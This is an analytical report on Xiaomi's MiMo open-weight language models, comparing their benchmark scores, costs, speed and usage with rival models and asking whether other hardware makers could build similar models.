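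The open-weight models also trailed the proprietary models by more on the hardest tests than in the overall score. In April, V2.5-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were six to eight points behind GPT-5.5 overall. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, the three scored between 4% and 12%, against 27% for GPT-5.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by specialists, they scored 34% to 36%, against 44%.

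### Tokens and cost

The cost of using a model depends on both its price per token and the number of tokens it uses, and one model may need several times as many as another for the same job. In March, V2-Pro used 77 million output tokens to complete the index, compared with 89 million for Kimi K2.5 and 109 million for GLM-5. The run cost $348, about a seventh of the $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Xiaomi has since cut its prices. V2-Pro cost $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. V2.6-Pro costs less than half as much for input and less than a third as much for output. Artificial Analysis now reports an average cost per task, which is $0.13 for V2.6-Pro. SpaceX's Grok 4.7 also scored 46 in September, and according to 新智元 it cost $3.74 per task, nearly 30 times as much.

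The same article claims that V2.6-Pro offers twice the intelligence of V2.5 for the same money. Xiaomi did keep the price per token unchanged, but V2.6-Pro costs $0.13 per task, about two and a half times as much as V2.5-Pro did at $0.05. Most of the difference must come from the newer model reading and writing more text. Moving an existing application from V2.5-Pro to V2.6-Pro is therefore likely to raise its bill.

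A smaller model is not necessarily cheaper either. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B* lists the Qwen model at $0.48 per task, nearly ten times V2.5-Pro's cost, even though Qwen has only about 35 billion parameters and scored eight points lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro is another cheap large model. In June, on version 4.1, it cost $0.04 per task and scored two points higher than V2.5-Pro.

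Speed is a weaker point and varies more. Franzen reported about 134 tokens per second for V2.6-Pro at its launch. Artificial Analysis later listed it at 51, below the average of 67 for comparable models. Speed depends on the servers and how busy they are, so it needs checking again at the time of use.

### Xiaomi's figures against independent ones

Xiaomi reports a score of 48.0 for V2.5-Pro on Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis measured 34% to 36% for V2.5-Pro and its two closest open-weight rivals, 12 to 14 points below Xiaomi's figure.

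Tool use probably explains this difference, but that has not been confirmed. Developers often run the exam with web search and code execution, and it is much easier for a model that can look up facts. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, the exam's successor in its index, without tools, and it probably ran the original the same way. If Xiaomi's 48.0 is a score with tools, the two figures measure different things and both can be correct. If it is a score without tools, Xiaomi reported a far higher result than an outside tester obtained, which would be a reason to distrust the rest of its table. In either case, the lower figure is better for comparing MiMo with Kimi or DeepSeek, because Artificial Analysis tested all three.

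A developer's account of an independent ranking can differ from the original. Xiaomi said V2-Pro ranked eighth worldwide on the index, but the firm that publishes the index ranked it tenth in its article on the model. Such rankings often list one model several times at different settings, and Xiaomi may have counted each model only once. Both ranked it second in China, behind GLM-5.

Settings can affect a score more than the choice of model does. V2.5-Pro scores 26 on version 4.3 when it reasons before answering and 18 when it does not. On version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, at ten times the cost. A fair comparison therefore includes the setting as well as the version.

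### Version 5 and the private tests

Artificial Analysis (2026) built 60% of version 5 on questions or answers that it or the tests' makers keep secret. This helps in judging MiMo in particular, because MiMo-V2.5-Base could reproduce so much of the public HumanEval test. The gap between the best open-weight and the best proprietary model widened from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had promised but not yet released, scored 46. Kimi's 46 isn't comparable with V2.6-Pro's 46 on version 4.3. The best models with released weights, GLM-5.3 and an October update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32, behind even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36.

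The announcement does not mention V2.6-Pro, whose weights Xiaomi had released five weeks earlier. If Artificial Analysis had tested the model by then, it scored no more than 32 and had lost its lead over GLM-5.3. But the firm may not have tested it yet. In early November, Sebastian Raschka, who maintains a gallery of model designs, found totals for version 5 for only 15 of the gallery's 110 models.

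The results give little support to the idea that the open models fell behind on private tests because they had been trained on the old public ones. The private tests are AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode, CritPt and AA-Omniscience, with a combined weight of 60%. If contamination were the main cause, the gap between open and closed models should be widest on these tests. Artificial Analysis found it widest on two tests that are not private: HLE-Diamond, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 68%, and Terminal-Bench-Science, where Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. The gap was 27 points on CritPt, the private physics test, and 18 on FrontierCode, where DeepSeek was the best of the open models.

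Version 5 also differs from its predecessor in subject and difficulty, so a lower score could mean that a model is bad at scientific work. The results don't rule out contamination for any model either. Terminal-Bench-Science is public but new, and few models have had a chance to train on it. A proper test for contamination would compare a model's scores on public and private questions of equal difficulty. Artificial Analysis has made this possible by publishing a new set of AA-Omniscience questions that it matched to the private set. If a future MiMo model did much better on the published questions than on the private ones, there would be reason to suspect that it had trained on them.

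Developers can also improve scores without seeing any test questions, by training on the same kind of task. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive but well understood, and that making meaningful tests is harder. Keeping questions private does little to prevent this kind of training, because developers still know what type of task to expect. New types of task are more effective, at least until developers have had time to train for them.

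### The position in December 2026

Because the index cannot compare models across versions, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index, a different measure from the same firm. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so models evaluated on different tests can be placed on one scale.

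On 3 December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own composite of many benchmarks, found that the best open models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, so a lag of several months does not depend on one firm's choice of tests.

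Raschka gives no figure for MiMo among the leaders. If the Progress Index includes V2.6-Pro, the model scores below Kimi's 337 and is therefore at least three months behind the best proprietary models. It is unclear how V2.6-Pro compares with Ergo, GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek on this scale. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so V2.6-Pro led the open-weight models for at most about six weeks.

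### Other tests of V2.6-Pro

According to 快科技's *小米MiMo-V2.6-Pro上线仅三周* (2026), Xiaomi announced in October that V2.6-Pro was first among open models in three other rankings: FrontierCode 1.1, where it scored 45%; a test of finding and repairing security flaws; and Agent Arena, which rates models on real users' sessions. Outside organisations produced these results, but Xiaomi selected them. The FrontierCode 1.1 ranking also dated quickly. Two weeks later, the updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best open-weight model on FrontierCode 2.0, with 28%.

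MiMo did less well in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open models and tests how many known errors each model can find in research papers. The team ran the downloaded weights of V2.6-Pro on its own servers rather than using Xiaomi's API. V2.6-Pro found 36.8% of the errors, well behind GLM-5.3 (51.5%) and Kimi K3 (48.8%), and slightly ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (33.5%). GPT-6 Astra found 77.4%. The team had an interest in the outcome because it had entered its own model, but that model scored slightly lower than MiMo, at 35.7%.

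This contradicts the September index, on which V2.6-Pro was ahead of both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Each model read each paper only once, but a gap of 12 points over some 700 errors is too large to be chance. Most of Kimi K3's advantage over V2.6-Pro was in minor errors. Of the 47 serious errors, GLM-5.3 found 42, Kimi K3 found 32 and V2.6-Pro found 30. GLM-5.3 is clearly a better choice than V2.6-Pro for checking research papers.

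## How to judge who uses MiMo and what Xiaomi's entry shows about hardware makers

On 11 March 2026 a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter without a developer's name. Its profile listed a trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, which matched what Chinese media expected of DeepSeek's unreleased V4. A week later Xiaomi's MiMo team said Hunter Alpha was an early test build of V2-Pro, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*.

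### What Hunter Alpha's popularity showed

Many developers had wrongly guessed that the model came from DeepSeek. In Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026), published just before the announcement, the engineer Daniel Dewhurst called its way of reasoning the strongest sign of this. The chatbot also gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date as DeepSeek's own chatbot. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests, correctly thought it was probably not DeepSeek V4, because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing models. Developers fix the way a model splits text into tokens before they train it, so tokenization is better evidence of origin than style.

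The wrong guess also affects how well the trial measures quality. Nobody chose Hunter Alpha out of loyalty to Xiaomi, or avoided it because a phone company had made it. But people who believed they had early access to DeepSeek's next flagship had a reason to try it however good it was. In a proper blind test, users judge which of two unnamed models gave the better answer, whereas OpenRouter's users picked Hunter Alpha from a list that showed it was very large and free.

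Still, programmers would be unlikely to keep using a bad model for days, even a free one. The Decoder's *Xiaomi launches three MiMo AI models to power agents, robots, and voice* reports Xiaomi's claim that Hunter Alpha topped OpenRouter's daily rankings for several days and was used mainly for coding.

The token counts need more care. OpenRouter's statistics showed 160 billion tokens by Sunday 15 March. Xiaomi claimed more than a trillion on Wednesday 18 March, and Park and Baptista of Reuters reported 1.5 trillion the next day. If the first two figures measure the same thing, daily use rose from about 35 billion tokens to about 280 billion within a week. A free model in the news could grow that fast, but Xiaomi may have counted differently.

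A trillion tokens does not require a huge number of users either, because a coding agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, and each repeat counts toward the total. An agent that sends 100,000 tokens a hundred times uses 10 million tokens on one job, so 100,000 such jobs would reach a trillion.

At V2-Pro's launch prices, a trillion tokens would have cost between $1 million, if all were input, and $3 million, if all were output. Requests longer than 256,000 tokens would have cost twice as much. Xiaomi gave the tokens away, so usage during the trial doesn't measure how many people would have paid. Xiaomi did get data in return. A notice on the profile page warned that the provider logged all prompts and answers and might use them to improve the model, which gave companies with confidential code good reason to stay away.

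Zhipu had tested GLM-5 in the same way in February, under the name Pony Alpha. In August another anonymous model, Ox Alpha, came with a free allowance of 100 trillion tokens a day for a week. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* still described Hunter Alpha as the debut of DeepSeek V4, five months after Xiaomi had identified the model as its own.

### Use after the free trial

Figures from after the free period are better evidence of demand. When Xiaomi launched V2-Pro, it offered another free week through five programming and agent tools. That offer should have ended in late March. On 12 April, Digital Applied's *Chinese AI Models Q2 2026* (2026) put Xiaomi at 4.21 trillion tokens a week, or 21.1% of OpenRouter's traffic, against 7.5% for OpenAI. Digital Applied is a marketing agency and not a strong source. If its figures are right and no other free offer was running, many developers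 were paying for MiMo a month after the anonymous trial.

In July, Xiaomi still had a model among the six most popular on OpenRouter, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. All six came from Chinese developers, and Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. The article attributes much of the shift to Chinese models to cost. It cites a June UBS report that found about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way, often by sending simple tasks to cheaper models. Demand based on low prices is real, but it can move quickly to a cheaper rival.

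OpenRouter's users are also unusually willing to switch models, since the service is designed to make switching easy. The investor Tunguz found that use of open models jumps when new ones come out and that the most-used model keeps changing, from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi and later to newer models, including MiMo. OpenRouter's data also exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or through Alibaba's cloud. A company could therefore have a threefold lead over OpenAI on OpenRouter and still have a tiny share of the whole market.

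### Downloads, likes and derived models

Hugging Face publishes how many times an open-weight model was downloaded in the past month, how many likes it has, and how many models other people have derived from it.

A download is usually a request for one of a model's files, often the small configuration file, so it does not necessarily mean that someone copied the whole model. Automated systems can make the same request thousands of times. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls downloads a very noisy measure, though the best available, and counts a derived model only if it has more than five downloads of its own.

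Likes mostly measure attention at launch. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), which covers Hugging Face's report on the first seven months of 2026, reports 1.55 billion downloads in that period but only 5,156 likes for a small 2022 model that helps software search text. That is about 300,000 downloads per like, compared with about 60 for Kimi K3. Only one model was in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes.

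Model size has a large effect on downloads. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. Few people can run a trillion-parameter model, and a company that runs one can download it once and serve thousands of customers, who aren't counted in Hugging Face's figures.

A fair comparison would take all three numbers on the same day from the pages of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Pro and the largest open Qwen model. The published figures come from different dates, so only very large differences between them are meaningful. A May copy of the page for Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* (2026) shows 69,561 downloads in a month. All Qwen models together had 2.045 billion downloads in seven months, or about 290 million a month. That is about 4,000 times as many, but the comparison is between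 one enormous model and a family of several hundred, many of them small enough to run on a laptop.

Kimi is a better comparison for MiMo. Models with over 70 billion parameters account for 88% of Moonshot's downloads, compared with 55% of DeepSeek's, and Xiaomi's recent releases are also mostly large. Interconnects found that downloads of Kimi, GLM and MiniMax models are very small compared with Qwen's, so low download numbers for MiMo would be normal for a newer developer of large models.

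On launch day, within about an hour of the last update, Xiaomi's page showed 74 likes for V2.6-Pro and 80 for V2.6-Flash. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). These counts cover very different periods, so comparing the models requires looking up their current totals.

Derived models are the best of the three measures of influence, because making one takes work. Hugging Face's summer report counted 151,448 based on Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, as Constellation Research noted. By the autumn report there were more than 170,000, which fits that rate. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives Alibaba's own count as over 300,000 in August, about twice Hugging Face's. Alibaba may include other download sites, but whatever the reason for the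 gap, a developer's count should not be compared directly with a host's.

Xiaomi itself added to Qwen's total with its 9-billion-parameter model of September 2026, even though it had trained MiMo-7B from scratch.

Support in other companies' software is another sign of use, though a modest one. vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, has instructions for five MiMo models on its page *MiMo (Xiaomi)*. It has similar pages for some 50 developers and model families, so a serious open model's absence would be more notable than its inclusion. Dell, which sells servers to companies, also lists Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* in its catalogue of Hugging Face models. The listing makes the model easier for a cautious company to adopt, but it does not show that any has.

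### Could another hardware company do the same?

Xiaomi went from its first small model to the top of the open-weight ranking in 17 months, but that alone doesn't show that any large maker of consumer devices could do the same. The argument that they could is that such companies have cash from other businesses, can hire researchers, can learn from methods their rivals publish, and have millions of customers who already own devices on which the model could be useful. Each of these points is partly true of Xiaomi.

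Xiaomi has the money. In December 2025 it expected to spend about 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on research and development in 2026, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi to invest $5.6 billion in R&D next year* (2025). In March its chief executive, Lei Jun, promised at least 60 billion yuan ($8.7 billion) for AI over three years, but he did not say how it would be spent, according to The Standard's *China's Xiaomi to invest $8.7 bn in AI over three years*. Xiaomi also works on robots and AI for cars, so language models will get only part of the AI money.

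The much smaller cost of reinforcement learning has made entry look cheap. Franzen reports that this training cost about $2.62 million for V2.6-Pro and took less than six days, with another $850,000 for V2.6-Flash. Of the $2.62 million, 43.5% went to updating the model, 43.8% to generating its attempts and 12.7% to grading them. The Pro total works out at about $3.50 per attempt.

That sum leaves out the earlier and larger stage, in which the model learns from text. A rough estimate is possible for V2.5-Pro, which has the same dimensions as V2.6-Pro and, according to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* page, trained on 27 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

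6 × (42 × 10⁹) × (27 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 4.7 million hours for this. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $9.5 million, more than three times the cost of the reinforcement learning. The true figure could easily be half or double that.

The cost of the two stages together still excludes salaries, data and failed experiments. Luo Fuli said the team had spent nearly six months before these runs studying how far reinforcement learning could scale. Xiaomi announced an AI budget of at least 16 billion yuan (roughly $2.2 billion) for 2026, and $2.62 million is about 0.1% of that. Another company could perhaps repeat the final run for $2.62 million if Xiaomi gave it the starting model, the tasks and the team.

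Other hardware makers will find Xiaomi's hiring harder to copy than its spending. Luo brought experience from DeepSeek, and Lei said that the team behind V2-Pro had an average age of 25 and that over half its members had doctorates or came from Peking or Tsinghua University. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi CEO Lei Jun announces launch of AI talent recruitment programme* (2026), Xiaomi was also recruiting in Beijing, Nanjing and Shenzhen. A company without many such graduates nearby would find it difficult to build a similar team, and every hardware maker that follows Xiaomi will compete for the same people.

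Published methods have clearly helped, since mixture-of-experts designs and reinforcement learning on checkable problems were both public before MiMo-7B came out. The main gap in what developers publish is training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data description that the standard definition of open source requires. A newcomer can copy a model's design from a technical report but must collect and filter trillions of tokens itself.

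### MiMo in Xiaomi's phones, cars and homes

Xiaomi's devices ought to be its biggest advantage over DeepSeek or Moonshot. In December 2025 the company had 742 million monthly users and 1.04 billion connected devices, according to DoNews' page on *MiMo*. The user figure covers Xiaomi's products in general, and only some of those people will have used a MiMo model.

The clearest product is MiClaw, an agent that operates a phone's apps for its owner. Xiaomi began testing it in March 2026 with invited users of certain phones. *Xiaomi to Invest Over USD8.7 Billion in AI During Next Three Years* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as using MiMo models and as closely tied to Xiaomi's operating system and its range of phones, cars and home devices. There is less evidence for cars. Xiaomi has shown V2-Omni identifying pedestrians and oncoming vehicles in dashcam footage, but this demonstration is far from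 being a feature that drivers use. In September, Xiaomi also released desktop apps for Windows and Mac that do not depend on its hardware, as Mehta reported.

The flagship models do not run on Xiaomi's devices. vLLM lists a memory requirement of 680 gigabytes for V2.6-Pro and 208 for V2.6-Flash, while a high-end phone has about 16. A phone that uses either model sends the request to a data centre, and a Samsung or Apple phone could do the same. Making the phone gives Xiaomi control of the operating system, which lets an agent like MiClaw work across apps, but Xiaomi would have that control with a rented model too.

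This makes it harder to say what Xiaomi gets for its money. Park and Baptista report that Chinese technology companies hope to earn more from agents than from chatbots, because agents use far more tokens and price competition has made chatbots cheap. But if Xiaomi sold 4.21 trillion tokens every week for a year, all at V2.6-Pro's output price of $0.87 per million, it would take in about $190 million, while its promised AI spending averages about $2.9 billion a year. Xiaomi also sells access outside OpenRouter, but its total sales would need to be about 15 times that volume to cover the spending. The investment makes more sense if it helps sell phones and cars, but there is little public evidence yet on whether it does.

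Xiaomi's shares rose on 19 March, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, after an earlier fall caused by fears that more expensive memory chips would reduce its profits. But Lei announced the AI budget at the launch of a new electric car, so the rise may have had more to do with the car than with AI.

Other hardware companies have made different choices. Apple has far more cash than Xiaomi and its own huge base of devices, but in January 2026 it agreed to base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. A device maker with money and customers evidently does not have to train its own flagship model. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 model repositories on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026. Many of these are versions tuned to their own chips, which helps to sell the chips. AMD published no original model with over 100 billion parameters in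 that time, while Nvidia released one with 561 billion. Xiaomi has no comparable chip business that it could promote through MiMo.

Xiaomi's case supports the conclusion that a rich hardware company with access to China's AI graduates can build a competitive open-weight model quickly. It is still unknown whether building a model is a better use of the money than renting one.

### Openness and the end of the V2.5 API

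Xiaomi has been unusually open about how it trains its models. It put V2.6 under the MIT licence, released resources for reinforcement learning and showed the training runs live. TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) describes a public dashboard with rewards, the number of attempts, the time per step, the running cost of computing and coding scores from partway through training. Outsiders could watch the results arrive, which made it harder for Xiaomi to leave out unflattering results later. They still had to trust that the logs were accurate, and Xiaomi chose which runs to show.

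The open weights mattered in October, when Xiaomi withdrew V2.5 and V2.5-Pro from its API. V2.5-Pro had been available for only about six months. The change was probably an improvement for most customers, but a company that has tested its software with one model may not want to switch, even to a better one. TechNode reports that the default limit on answer length quadrupled for V2.5 users, from 32,768 tokens to 131,072, which could mean longer answers and higher bills.

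Customers who wanted to stay on V2.5-Pro could run the weights themselves if they had servers with the 1,224 gigabytes of memory that vLLM lists for it, but using another provider was more practical. Doubleword's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* page listed the model in September at $0.44 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, and at half those prices for work that can wait. The full prices are almost exactly what Xiaomi charges for V2.6-Pro. Doubleword has no phone business to subsidise it, so its prices are weak evidence that Xiaomi is not selling MiMo far below cost. Other providers can't offer V2-Pro, the model that became famous as Hunter Alpha, because Xiaomi never released its weights.
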